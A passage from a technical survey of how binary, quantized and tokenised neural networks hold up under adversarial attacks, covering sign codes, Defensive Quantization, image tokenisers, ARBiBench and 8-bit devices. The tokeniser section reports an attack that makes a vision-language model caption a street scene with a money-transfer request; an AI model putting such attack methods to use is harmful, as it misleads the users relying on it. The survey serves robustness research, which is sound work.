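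They first tested whether the signs in the last hidden layer are enough to classify an image. For each test image, they found the 15 training images whose signs differed in the fewest places and took a majority vote of their labels. This classifier does not use the sizes of the activations or the network's final weights. They ran it on 540 large networks, including fully connected networks, ResNet-18s and vision transformers, with four activation functions and three datasets. Its accuracy closely tracked that of the full networks.

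In shallow or narrow networks, however, the signs lost substantial information. The gap fell below 3 percentage points only when networks were both deep and wide enough. Near that threshold, a fully connected network with eight layers of 1,024 units scored 82.6% on SVHN, while its signs alone gave about 78%. With ten layers, the figures were 83.0% and about 82.5%.

The comparison between flipping signs and randomising sizes is biased towards showing that signs matter more. When Göring and colleagues flipped 20% of the signs, the errors could spread through later layers, and accuracy fell to about 10%. When they randomised the sizes, they recorded every sign from a normal run and reimposed those signs at each layer, which stopped the random sizes from flipping signs in later layers.

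When every size is randomised, the final classifier receives the last layer's original signs multiplied by random numbers, whatever happened in earlier layers. The residual networks' 93% to 95% accuracy is therefore mainly evidence about the last layer. Fully connected networks did worse. On SVHN, their accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points with ReLU, and by 34 and 32 with its smoother relatives GELU and SiLU. It fell by only about 2 with tanh, an S-shaped function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically.

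Göring and colleagues explain the role of layer width by splitting each class score into two parts. The first part replaces each activation's magnitude with the average for its sign, so it depends only on the signs. The second is the remainder. If most units' signs favour the predicted class, the sign part of that class's lead grows in proportion to the number of units, *d*. The remainder grows only as √*d* if the units' contributions to it are roughly unrelated, because they partly cancel. The ratio of the sign part to the remainder is then about four times as large in a layer 16 times as wide.

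They also prove a limit on how often the sign part alone would choose a different class from the full network. With *C* classes, this limit is (*C* − 1) times the average of 1/*Z*², where *Z* is the smallest such ratio across the rival classes. With ten classes and a *Z* of 10 for every image, the two would disagree on at most 9% of images. The ratio stayed small in residual networks and in networks with tanh, so the theory doesn't account for the most striking results.

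The limit describes images drawn from the data, where random contributions mostly cancel, as in the linearity example. An attacker can choose an image on which the remainders all add up in the same direction, or on which the signs themselves are wrong.

Another experiment tested whether networks need images of the same class to share similar signs. Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the patterns of active units apart within each class. For two images with patterns *g_i* and *g_j*, the penalty is (*g_i* · *g_j*)², averaged over all same-class pairs. The patterns used smooth approximations to on and off so that gradients could pass through them.

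A fully connected network with SiLU still reached 97% accuracy on its SVHN training images, but its test accuracy fell from about 80% to 40%. On average, only 34% of a training image's five nearest neighbours by sign belonged to the same class. ReLU and GELU networks behaved similarly, while tanh networks partly resisted the penalty. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have changed other properties of the networks, so the shared signs may not fully explain the drop in test accuracy. The experiment does show that a binary pattern doesn't prevent memorisation. Eight layers of 1,024 units have 8,192 signs, more than enough to give every training image a different pattern.

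An implicit binary code can evidently coexist with adversarial vulnerability. Göring and colleagues found such a code in ResNet-18, among other networks, and plain PGD reduced the accuracy of Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-18 to 0% on CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues flipped signs at random and did not attack images, so they did not measure how many signs an adversarial example changes, or in which layers.

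Their results don't rule out that an attack builds up by first changing the sizes of activations and flips their signs only later. If so, rounding at every layer would interrupt it. But the near-zero accuracy of fully binarised networks under the rescaled attack suggests that attackers can flip enough signs anyway.

### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust without making them less continuous. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of its CIFAR-10 table with entries up to 2024. The top network, a large residual network from 2023, classified 93.27% of unmodified images correctly and 71.07% under attack with perturbations of size 8/255. The runner-up reached 93.25% and 70.69%. Both used 50 million synthetic images in training.

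Networks without adversarial training usually fall to about zero accuracy under the same budget. Continuity can't be what keeps them there, because adversarially trained networks are continuous too. The result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues well, because adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile features. It also fits the superposition account if such training reduces crowding, as it did in Gorton and Lewis's small networks. The best network in the table still misclassified more than a quarter of the images under attack.

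Networks with binary weights also benefit from adversarial training, but less. Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models with High Efficiency*, trained small residual networks on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, with either full-precision or binary weights. They binarised the weights gradually, by using a mixture of each real-valued weight *w* and its binary version *b*:

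$$u = \frac{\lambda b + w}{\lambda + 1}$$

With λ = 1 the weight in use is halfway between the two, and with λ = 9 it is 90% of the way to the binary value. The method increases λ during training, then uses *b* alone at the end. In a single noisy ResNet-20, the method gave 43.9% accuracy under a 20-step version of FGSM, compared with 42.5% for BinaryConnect, which uses binary weights from the start.

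The table compares full-precision networks with gradually binarised ones at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The last pair are ensembles that average five ResNet-20s, with random noise added inside each network.

| Network | Weights | Unmodified images | FGSM | 20-step FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Full-precision | 76.3% | 51.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-20 | Binary | 66.8% | 43.4% | 40.7% | 52.1% |
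| ResNet-34 | Full-precision | 77.8% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-34 | Binary | 70.3% | 46.4% | 43.3% | 54.8% |
| Five noisy ResNet-20s | Full-precision | 80.6% | 58.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Five noisy ResNet-20s | Binary | 75.4% | 51.6% | 46.9% | 61.5% |

The binary-weight networks score lower in every column, but they are also less accurate on unmodified images. Under the 20-step attack, all six networks keep between 61% and 64% of their original accuracy. Binary weights therefore seem to make these networks less accurate overall rather than especially fragile. The gap also shrinks with size, from 6.0 points for a single ResNet-20 to 3.4 for the ensemble of five under the 20-step attack.

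The scores show no obvious masking, since the 20-step attack does more damage than the single-step one and transferred attacks do less than direct ones. Unexpectedly, FGSM images made on a different binary-weight network cut the accuracy of a two-member binary ensemble to 55.2%, while images made on the ensemble's full-precision counterpart left it at 62.9%. Networks with binary weights may share some weaknesses that full-precision networks lack.

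## Whether a discrete layer absorbs a small change or enlarges it

After a small change to a layer's input, most units still round to the same value, but a few are usually close enough to a threshold to flip. Whether the layer absorbs the change depends on how many units cross a threshold and how much each one's output changes when it does.

### A layer of 1,000 units

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units whose pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A change to the image lowers every pre-activation by 0.1. If the layer outputs the pre-activations unrounded, its output moves by an L2 distance of √(1,000 × 0.1²), or about 3.2. If the layer uses sign units, only the units with pre-activations between 0 and 0.1, about 4% or 40 units, flip from +1 to -1. Each flip changes a unit's output by 2, so the layer's output moves by √(40 × 2²), or about 12.6.

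So 960 units absorb the change completely, but the layer's output still moves four times as far as it would without rounding. Both outputs have a length of about 31.6, so the two distances are comparable. The change is 10% of that length without rounding and 40% with it. In a ReLU layer, the change would also be about 10% of the output's length.

The table shows the same calculation for other shifts. In the last column, half of the pre-activations cluster around +1 and half around -1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each cluster.

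| Shift per unit | No rounding | Sign units, bell curve | Sign units, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 31.6 | 36.9 | 31.6 |
| 1.2 | 37.9 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| 2.0 | 63.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 |

With the bell curve, the sign layer enlarges every shift below about 1.26 standard deviations, the smallest ones most. Above that, its output changes less than the unrounded layer's, because no unit can change by more than 2. With the clusters, the sign layer absorbs nearly everything up to a shift of about 0.5. Its output change then quickly catches up with the unrounded layer's as the whole upper cluster reaches the threshold.

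These figures are averages, and for very small shifts individual results can differ widely from them. With the bell curve and a shift of 0.001, the expected number of flips is 0.4. About two times in three, no unit flips and the layer absorbs the change. In the other cases, which an attacker can search for, the output moves by at least 2, more than 60 times as far as it would without rounding.

### The general form

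Suppose that a layer rounds to levels a distance *D* apart, that its values are spread evenly between the thresholds, and that each value shifts by *r*, which is smaller than *D*. A value crosses a threshold with probability *r*/*D*, and if it does, its rounded version jumps by *D*. The mean squared change is therefore

$$\frac{r}{D} \times D^2 = rD$$

compared with *r*² without rounding. If *D* is 1 and *r* is 0.1, this is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so the L2 distance grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

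For a shift *r* larger than *D*, the mean squared change is *r*² + *f*(1 − *f*)*D*², where *f* is the fractional part of *r*/*D*. The extra term is between 0 and *D*²/4, so with evenly spread values rounding never reduces the mean squared change, and it makes little difference to shifts much larger than a step.

If the values are not evenly spread, the effect of a small shift depends on their density at the thresholds. With one threshold and a density of *p* there, a fraction *pr* of the units cross it, and the mean squared change is *prD*². For the sign units above, *D* is 2 and *p* is about 0.4 for the bell curve, so the mean squared change is about 1.6*r*. For the two clusters, *p* is practically zero.

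*A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jacques, 2013) relates this calculation to Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century problem about the chance that a needle dropped on a floor of parallel boards lands across a joint. Two similar inputs correspond to the ends of the needle, and the rounding thresholds correspond to the joints. A needle shorter than the gap between joints crosses either 0 or 1 of them, so the mean number of crossings equals the mean of its square. The mean squared change therefore grows with *r* rather than *r*².

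Jacques also proves that a coarse code can record small distances well if it has enough units. His units have random weights and random offsets, which spread the values evenly. The average absolute difference between two codes is then proportional to the distance between the inputs, apart from two errors that shrink as the number of units grows. Widening such a layer therefore makes it record small changes more accurately rather than absorb them.

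### What the next layer receives

The change can also be measured by absolute size instead of L2 distance. With evenly spread values, the mean absolute change is (*r*/*D*) × *D* = *r*, the same as without rounding, so rounding concentrates the change in a few units without adding to its total. In the bell curve example, the total absolute change is 100 without rounding and about 80 with sign units.

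Which measure matters depends on the next layer. Suppose one of its units has a weight of +*m* or -*m* for each of the 1,000 inputs. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the changes, the contributions mostly cancel, and the unit's pre-activation typically shifts by *m* times the L2 distance, which is 3.2*m* without rounding and 12.6*m* with it. If the signs of the weights match those of the changes, the contributions add up, and the shift is 100*m* without rounding and 80*m* with it.

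A sign layer adds a lot of scattered noise, but it passes on coordinated changes, which attacks rely on, at about four-fifths of their strength. The growth in L2 distance therefore doesn't prove that binary networks are easier to fool. But the layer also doesn't remove the build-up that, according to the linearity hypothesis, causes adversarial examples.

Scattered noise can also do damage by growing over several layers. In a wide layer of sign units with random weights and no offsets, the share of bits that differ between two inputs equals the angle between the inputs divided by 180 degrees. Two inputs 5.7 degrees apart differ in about 3% of their bits, which puts their codes about 21 degrees apart. Three more layers of the same kind increase the angle to about 40, 56 and then 68 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated codes.

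*A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks* (2019) analyses this growth for networks with random weights. With sign units, the function that maps the similarity of two inputs to the similarity of their codes is infinitely steep where the inputs are identical, so the smallest differences grow fastest. In theory, information about how similar the inputs were fades with a characteristic depth of less than three layers, and rounding at random makes that depth even shorter. Training can change the weights a great deal, so the result describes a binary network's sensitivity only before training.

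### Margins decide, and rounding does not create them

The two clusters in the table absorb small shifts because nearly every unit has a wide margin, as the bit-stability condition requires. A sign function does not itself make pre-activations cluster like this, and ordinary training may not either. In Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the two peaks in a last-layer unit's values were typically too close together to leave a gap.

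Some data already has a margin between its values and the rounding threshold. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied rounded pixels, a discretised input whose margins are easy to measure. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. With two levels and a threshold at 0.5, a black pixel still rounds to black if an attacker raises it by 0.3. An attack of that size could change the level of only 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image.

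Rounding to two levels raised an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The white-box attack used a smooth substitute for the rounding step, so gradient masking alone does not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues also proved individual images robust by listing every code an attacker could reach and checking that the network classified all of them correctly. With an adversarially trained network behind the rounding step, this worked for 96.4% of test images at a budget of 0.1. At 0.2 it worked for only 25%, mostly because there were too many reachable codes to check.

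CIFAR-10 has no such gaps between pixel values. When each pixel was rounded to the nearest of 300 colours, an attacker could reach about 300²⁷⁶ codes for the median image. At an attack budget of 2/255, an ordinary network had 4.2% accuracy without rounding and 9.1% with eight levels per colour channel. Using a clustering algorithm to fit 300 colours to the data, much as vector quantisation does, was no better, with 8.6% accuracy.

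Coarser rounding did help at this small budget, but it reduced accuracy on unmodified images. A network retrained on two-level images kept 46.4% accuracy, but scored only 80.4% on unmodified images, compared with 95.0% for the original. Rounding made almost no difference to adversarially trained networks at 8/255, whose accuracy was 45.5% before and at most 47.2% after. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that levels that are far apart are hard to confuse, but also merge colours that the classifier needs to tell apart.

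A hidden layer could in principle avoid this conflict, because training can move its pre-activations away from the thresholds. Research on hardware faults suggests that this is hard to do directly. These faults flip stored weights between +1 and -1, and each flip moves a binary unit's pre-activation by a fixed step. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (2021) found that the margins of hidden units were strongly related to how well a network tolerated such faults.

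*Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) proposes training for these margins. For each unit and each training example, it adds a penalty of max(0, *b* − *T*), where *T* is the number of flips the unit can withstand and *b* is the number wanted. If *b* is 5, the penalty is 2 for a unit that withstands 3 flips and 0 for one that withstands 5 or more. But *MCEL* (2026) reports that attempts to improve fault tolerance by optimising the hidden-layer margin had been unsuccessful, and that margins between the final class scores gave better results. Wide margins may be even harder to secure against changes to an image, which can shift every unit in a layer at once.

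### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues measured whether trained networks absorb small changes or enlarge them. The networks used ReLU6, a ReLU that caps its output at 6, and the researchers rounded only the activations, keeping the weights in full precision. With one bit per activation, each unit's output is binary.

Lin and colleagues compared the first layer's output on 128 CIFAR-10 test images with its output on adversarial versions of them. Rounding to 3 bits reduced the relative L2 distance between the outputs when the perturbation budget was below about 3/255 and increased it above that. If the values were spread smoothly, rounding should instead enlarge the smallest shifts most. The result looks more like the example with two clusters, so perhaps few first-layer values lay close to a threshold, for example because many ReLU outputs are exactly zero. This is a guess, because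 Lin and colleagues did not report how far the values were from the thresholds.

An adversarial change of at most 8/255 per pixel is small compared with the range of pixel values, but in a VGG-16 the relative distance between ordinary and adversarial activations grew from layer to layer, and it grew faster with fewer bits. By the later layers, the change was large enough that rounding increased it further. The paper uses this to explain why rounding pixels can help while rounding hidden layers does harm.

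The remedy they propose is to stop the growth between rounding steps. A network's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can stretch a change, is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of 28 layers stretches changes by a factor of 1.2, the whole network could stretch them by a factor of about 165. Defensive Quantization therefore adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_l \lVert W_l^T W_l - I \rVert^2$$

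Here *W_l* is the weight matrix of layer *l*, *I* is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. If *W_l*ᵀ*W_l* equals *I*, multiplying a vector by *W_l* does not change its length.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many filters per layer, under FGSM at 8/255. In the last two columns β is 0.001.

| Activations | Unmodified, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | Unmodified, penalty | FGSM, penalty |
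|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5-bit | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4-bit | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3-bit | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2-bit | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1-bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Without the penalty, rounding clearly made the network more vulnerable. The 5-bit network is the best evidence, because it lost 9 points under attack and almost nothing on unmodified images. With the same rounding, a VGG-16 lost 25 points under attack. Attack images made on a separate network showed the same trend, so the loss is not specific to the white-box attack. The 1-bit network is weak evidence because it performed very poorly even without an attack.

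With the penalty, the rounded networks did slightly better than the full-precision one, by at most 2.7 points. Most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, which raised the full-precision network from 39.3% to 49.1%. With a weaker penalty, only the 1-bit network clearly benefited from rounding, and the 3-bit to 5-bit networks did worse than full precision.

FGSM is also a weak attack. Lin and colleagues ran PGD on the 1-bit version with a stronger penalty. With ten steps at 8/255, accuracy was 4%, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. With only two steps at 2/255, it was 62%, compared with 56%. On SVHN, the defense raised accuracy at 8/255 from 5% to 10%. Transferred PGD images cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% for the defended network and 64% for the ordinary one, although the paper describes the gain against black-box attacks as consistent.

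The method worked better when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% and accuracy on unmodified images from 86.6% to 87.5%. The experiments did not include an adversarially trained network with the penalty but without rounding, so the penalty may again account for most of the gain. Rounding alone did not help in a related test. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 48.9% under PGD with 2-bit ReLU6 activations and 50.5% at full precision. Under transferred attacks, the scores were 59.4% and 65.6%.

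The penalty can keep shifts small, but it cannot guarantee that they stay within the margins. A rounding step has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small shift across a threshold causes a full jump. The penalty also controls shifts less tightly in convolutional layers. *Gradient $\ell_1$ Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) points out that weight regularisation is well defined only for two-dimensional matrices, such as those of fully connected layers. Lin and colleagues rearranged each set of filters into such a matrix, but with 3-by-3 filters each input value appears in up to nine overlapping windows, so a layer that satisfies the penalty perfectly can still enlarge a change threefold.

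Later work has not settled whether Defensive Quantization works as a defence. Gupta and Ajanthan discuss it, but ran their rescaled attack on other networks. *Defending with Errors* (2022) compares it with its own method, which adds small errors to the arithmetic, and reports that its method was almost twice as robust to transferred attacks. But the quantized network in that comparison seems to have been an ordinary 4-bit one, since the description mentions no Lipschitz penalty. Running AutoAttack on the original design would be more informative than either study.

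Other studies of low-precision networks also disagree on whether quantisation helps or harms robustness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (Gorsline, Smith and Merkel, 2021) found that quantisation improved or reduced robustness to simple gradient attacks depending on the attack's strength, as a threshold effect would. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) found severe gradient masking and no robust protection, although attacks transferred poorly between networks. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) traces the conflicting results to differences in training, particularly whether researchers trained the networks for robustness and at what stage of quantisation they did so.

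### Discrete image tokenisers

Vector quantisation is now used at large scale in models that handle both text and images. An image tokeniser turns a picture into a sequence of codebook entries, called tokens, which a language model can process much like words. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested whether the codebook protects such systems. One tokeniser they tested, TiTok, describes an image with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Another, UniTok, uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each.

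The codebook divides the space of encoder outputs into cells, and every point in a cell gets the same token. The encoder itself is an ordinary continuous network. The attack ignores the tokens and pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from where it was:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here *h_i* is the encoder's vector for token *i* before rounding, *T* is the number of tokens, and δ is the change to the image *x*. Vectors that move far enough end up in other cells. The attacker needs no labels and no access to the codebook or to the model that uses the tokens.

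UniTok can classify images by matching them to text descriptions of the classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 0.0% under each of two attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. One was the attack on the encoder. The other was AutoAttack, which targeted the whole classifier and used a straight-through gradient for the rounding step. AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on TiTok from 93.6% to 2.6% on ten easy ImageNet classes.

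The attack keeps whichever altered image scores best on its objective, and it was less effective when it measured distances after rounding instead of before. In one test with a TiTok-based model at 4/255, accuracy was 50.2% when the attack measured distances after rounding and 37.8% when it measured them before. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test the same encoders without rounding, so their results show that the codebook failed to protect these models, but not whether it made them more vulnerable.

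They then fine-tuned only the encoder and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. For one pass through ImageNet, they trained the encoder to bring its output on an attacked image closer to the original encoder's output on the unmodified image. The table gives UniTok's ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack for different training budgets.

| Training budget | Unmodified images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
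|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

The mildest version of the training restored correct classification for almost a third of the images at 2/255 and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by less than half a point. Training at 8/255 raised accuracy at 2/255 to 40.3% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 9 points. Training above 8/255 reduced accuracy on unmodified images further, with little or no gain.

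The improvement carried over to a language model that answers questions about images. On three sets of questions, its average accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 10.0% to 47.1% with the tokeniser trained at 8/255, while its accuracy without an attack fell from 66.9% to 59.1%. With the original tokeniser, an attacker could also make the model caption a street scene with a request to transfer money, whereas with the fine-tuned tokeniser the model still described the scene.

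Before fine-tuning, the attack on the encoder at 4/255 changed an average of 125 or more of TiTok's 128 tokens, even for images that the model still classified correctly. Changing a token is therefore not always harmful, probably because different codebook entries can have similar meanings. After fine-tuning with budgets of 8/255 and above, the same attack changed no tokens on average.

In that state the codebook does absorb small changes, because the encoder's output stays in the right cells. But the protection is weaker than the token counts suggest, because those counts come from the attack on the encoder alone. AutoAttack at 2/255 still lowered the accuracy of the TiTok-based classifier trained at 8/255 from 89.6% to 69.0%. A prediction can change only if at least one token changes, so for about a fifth of the images the attack must have moved the encoder's output across a cell boundary.

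## How binary and full-precision networks compare on the same tests

The broadest direct comparison is ARBiBench. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in full precision and with seven binarisation methods, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then ran ten attacks on every network. The seven methods are the original one from Courbariaux and colleagues and later ones, such as XNOR-Net and ReActNet, that add scaling factors, movable thresholds or better substitute gradients. On unmodified images the binary networks were 2 to 3 points less accurate than the full-precision one on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 15 points less accurate on ImageNet.

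### White-box attacks on two datasets

The table shows accuracy under white-box attacks as a share of accuracy on unmodified images. For the seven binary networks, it gives the range. None of the networks had adversarial training.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binary | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.7% | 14.5–43.6% | 14.0% | 22.0–47.7% |
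| PGD, L-infinity | 7.9% | 0.0–4.6% | 2.5% | 5.7–26.3% |
| DeepFool | 37.0% | 1.4–15.2% | 21.9% | 44.3–60.0% |
| PGD, L2 | 25.2% | 1.0–15.6% | 6.2% | 16.6–50.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 34.1% | 6.6–24.9% | 26.6% | 39.9–68.2% |
| Average | 32.2% | 6.1–20.8% | 14.2% | 27.1–50.5% |

Under all five attacks, every binary network did worse than the full-precision one on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet. However, the perturbation budgets were very different, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and almost certainly 0.003 on ImageNet. The paper gives the ImageNet budget as 0.003 in the text and 0.03 in the caption of the results table, but the text also reports that a budget of 0.03 reduced the binary networks' accuracy to zero. A change of 0.003 is smaller than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the advantage on ImageNet applies to tiny changes and disappears at the usual budget of 0.03.

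Dividing by accuracy on unmodified images also favours less accurate networks. Suppose two networks each classify 20 of 100 images correctly under attack, but one classifies 70 of the unmodified images correctly and the other 55. The first scores 29% and the second 36%. This bias is too small to explain the ImageNet result. Without the division, average accuracy under attack is about 10% for full precision and 15% to 27% for the binary networks.

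To find out why the ranking reversed, Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-10. It sorts images from 50 ImageNet classes into ten groups, such as birds and snakes, with 6,000 images per group, as in CIFAR-10. They compared the full-precision network with the original binarisation method under PGD. The full-precision network was more robust at every image size from 32 to 224 pixels, so resolution doesn't explain the reversal. But when they cut the number of images per group towards 1,200, roughly what ImageNet has per class, the binary network was the more robust of the two. Narrowing both networks also helped the binary one, which nearly closed the gap at a quarter of the original width and was ahead at an eighth. The full-precision network's advantage therefore seems to depend on having enough data and capacity, though these experiments used only one binarisation method and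 one attack.

None of the white-box attacks was adapted to binary networks, for example by rescaling the class scores to avoid gradient masking. The attacks seem to have been weak even on the full-precision network, which kept 7.9% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan reduced a full-precision ResNet-18 to zero at almost the same budget. Masking could well have inflated the best ImageNet result, which came from the original binarisation method, because that method has no scaling factors. Masking is less likely to explain the later methods' results, since Gupta and Ajanthan found none in ImageNet networks with scaling factors.

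An earlier comparison also found that the ranking depends on the attack. *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a full-precision ResNet-18 and three binarised versions on ImageNet. Under FGSM at a strength of 8, the full-precision network kept 5.2% accuracy and the binary ones 2.2% to 2.7%. Under five steps of PGD at the weakest setting, the binary networks did better, keeping 8.8% to 15.1% accuracy compared with 3.1% for the full-precision network.

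### Attacks that use only queries

Binary networks have looked strongest under black-box attacks. ARBiBench includes five that query the network directly. Three of them, SPSA, NAttack and Square, use the class scores. SPSA estimates a slope from small random changes to the image, and NAttack learns a bell-shaped distribution of changes that are likely to fool the network. The other two, Boundary and Evolutionary, use only the predicted label. Boundary starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Evolutionary searches for such images with an evolution strategy, which takes fewer queries.

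Zhao and colleagues allowed 5,000 queries per image for the Square attack and 10,000 for the other attacks, and limited perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 0.03 on both datasets. The table uses the same normalised accuracy as before.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, full precision | CIFAR-10, binary | ImageNet, full precision | ImageNet, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 58.5% | 51.5–57.6% | 32.2% | 48.1–58.5% |
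| NAttack | 7.1% | 1.3–15.9% | 0.3% | 1.5–5.4% |
| Square | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Boundary | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% | 79.3% | 66.6–71.9% |
| Evolutionary | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

The large gap under the Evolutionary attack on CIFAR-10 can't reflect real robustness. The network with the original binarisation method scored 81.7% under the Evolutionary attack but 1.3% under NAttack, with the same budget and number of queries. NAttack found an adversarial example for nearly every image, so the Evolutionary attack must have failed on most images that have one.

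Such failures are likely because a binary network's scores change in steps. Suppose an attacker makes a small change to the input to measure how fast a class score rises, and the true average slope is 1. If the score is smooth, a change of 0.01 raises it by 0.01, and one probe is enough. If the score rises in steps of 1, the same probe usually changes nothing, but about one time in a hundred it crosses a step and raises the score by 1. The average is still 0.01, but the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.1. The attacker would have to average 100 probes from slightly different starting points to reduce the error to about 0.01, the size of the effect, and 10,000 to reduce it to about 0.001. Larger probes help because they cross steps more often.

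An attacker learns much less from a fixed number of queries to a binary network than from the same number to a smooth one. An attack that fails after 10,000 queries shows that this search method needs many queries, which matters if the attacker's queries are limited. The image may still have an adversarial example that the attack didn't find.

Vemparala and colleagues tested binary and full-precision networks on ImageNet with GenAttack, which keeps a population of altered images and repeatedly combines and mutates the most successful ones. At a strength of 8, going from 200 to 1,000 generations cut the full-precision ResNet-18's accuracy from 16.4% to 1.3%. The XNOR-Net version's accuracy fell only from 13.1% to 12.7%, and that of the most accurate binary version stayed near 26%. Single-step FGSM at the same strength reduced these two binary networks to 2.2% and 2.7%, so GenAttack had missed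 many adversarial examples that existed.

Both groups suggest that random searches may also fail because they are less likely to hit the pixels that matter in binary networks. In heat maps, the pixels that most influenced each prediction formed smaller, more concentrated regions for these networks. This could explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain NAttack's success on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can also avoid the search by making adversarial images on a substitute network. In ARBiBench, images made on full-precision networks transferred poorly to binary ones, but images made on one binary network transferred well to others. An attacker targeting a binary network would probably do much better by training a binary substitute than a full-precision one.

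### 8-bit devices and 0-1 loss networks

The same problem occurs with much finer rounding. Most chips for running neural networks on small devices use 8-bit arithmetic, so weights and activations have 256 possible values instead of two. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) compared 8-bit and full-precision versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. They reported their results alongside figures that Costa and Pinto published in 2024 for the same design.

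| Attack | Attacker's information | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Costa and Pinto) | – | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| ZOO | Class scores | 87.5% | 24.7% |
| Square, L-infinity | Class scores | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary | Label only | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| GeoDA | Label only | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| None (Huckelberry) | – | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| PGD on a substitute | Label only | 38.0% | 40.2% |

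The 8-bit network looks extremely robust against Square, and ZOO, which estimates slopes from small changes, doesn't lower its accuracy. Costa and Pinto attribute ZOO's failure to rounding, which can erase such changes and leave the attack with a slope of zero. But attacks that used only labels, and so had less information, did far more damage. Boundary and GeoDA needed larger changes on the 8-bit network (about 0.08, compared with 0.01 and 0.03), so it may be somewhat more robust, or the searches may have worked less well.

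For the last test, Huckelberry and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 to reproduce the labels that the 8-bit network gave to 50,000 images. This substitute agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of images. PGD images made using the substitute, with a budget of 8/255, damaged the 8-bit and full-precision networks about equally. This suggests that the two networks share the weakness and that rounding only obstructs some attacks, although the paper concludes that its method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware.

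The training method may also affect the robustness of a network with binary activations. In *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) trained a network of sign units with real-valued weights to minimise the 0-1 loss, which is the number of misclassified training images. This loss has no useful gradient, so their method changes a few weights at a time and keeps the changes that reduce the number of mistakes. They compared this network with a BNN and an ordinary network with smooth units, using only two CIFAR-10 classes. For each type of network, they separately trained 100 copies with 20 hidden units each and used the copies' majority vote as the prediction.

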